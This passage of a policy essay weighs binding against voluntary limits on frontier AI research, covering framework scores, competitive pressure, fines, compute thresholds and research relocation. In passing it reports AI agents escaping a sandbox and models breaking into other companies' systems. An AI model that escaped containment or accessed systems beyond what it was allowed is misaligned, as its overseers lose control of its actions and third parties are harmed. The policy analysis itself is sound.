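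The study scores documents rather than conduct, so a company with excellent sandboxes but a vague framework would score badly, while one that described a poor process in detail could score well. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores predate the incidents of 2026, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had assessed. The low scores are best read as a measure of how few commitments in these documents an outsider could have held the companies to.

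### Whether limits on research should be binding

The main argument for binding limits is that companies don't keep to voluntary ones under competitive pressure. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let each company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors did. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing the evaluation results it had promised. Six companies pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework but never did.

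A company can have a financial reason to take too few precautions even if it has no competitors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that isolating its training runs costs $50 million and prevents $80 million of expected damage, of which only $10 million would fall on the company itself. Isolation would leave society $30 million better off overall but the company $40 million worse off. A fine would have to exceed $40 million to change the company's decision, even if regulators caught every violation. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every 18 hours.

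Developers voluntarily made large sacrifices in 2026, including OpenAI's pauses and offline training, which is evidence against the claim that competition always prevents restraint. But OpenAI acted after its models had broken into other companies' systems, and it can reverse the decision at any time.

Opponents of binding limits argue that the science is too immature to write into law. When New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). California's bill prescribed no particular standards for developers' safety plans, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as a light-touch approach. If a law in 2025 had required only a tested sandbox, the sandbox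 that OpenAI's agents escaped from would have met the requirement.

The laws' thresholds for computing power already have this problem. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of data, so a model with 30 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens needs about 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU's threshold and far below the states', although models of this size can already perform many of the steps in self-replication. California requires an annual review of its definitions from 2027, but the department responsible can only recommend changes.

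This is a good argument against writing a particular sandbox design into law, but a much less persuasive one against requiring developers to state their boundaries precisely, let outsiders try to breach those boundaries and report every escape. Those duties would remain useful as the engineering changed. Regulators can also relax limits as evidence comes in, as they did with the American rules on recombinant DNA.

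The other objection, that strict rules would push research elsewhere, is stronger for experimental systems than for products. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules wherever it trains its models, but the EU has no such leverage over a model with no customers. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so a developer could avoid it by training and running an unreleased model in another state. Moving a large data centre is slow and expensive, which limits how quickly research could move, but a company that already has data centres in several places could move a single experiment within hours.
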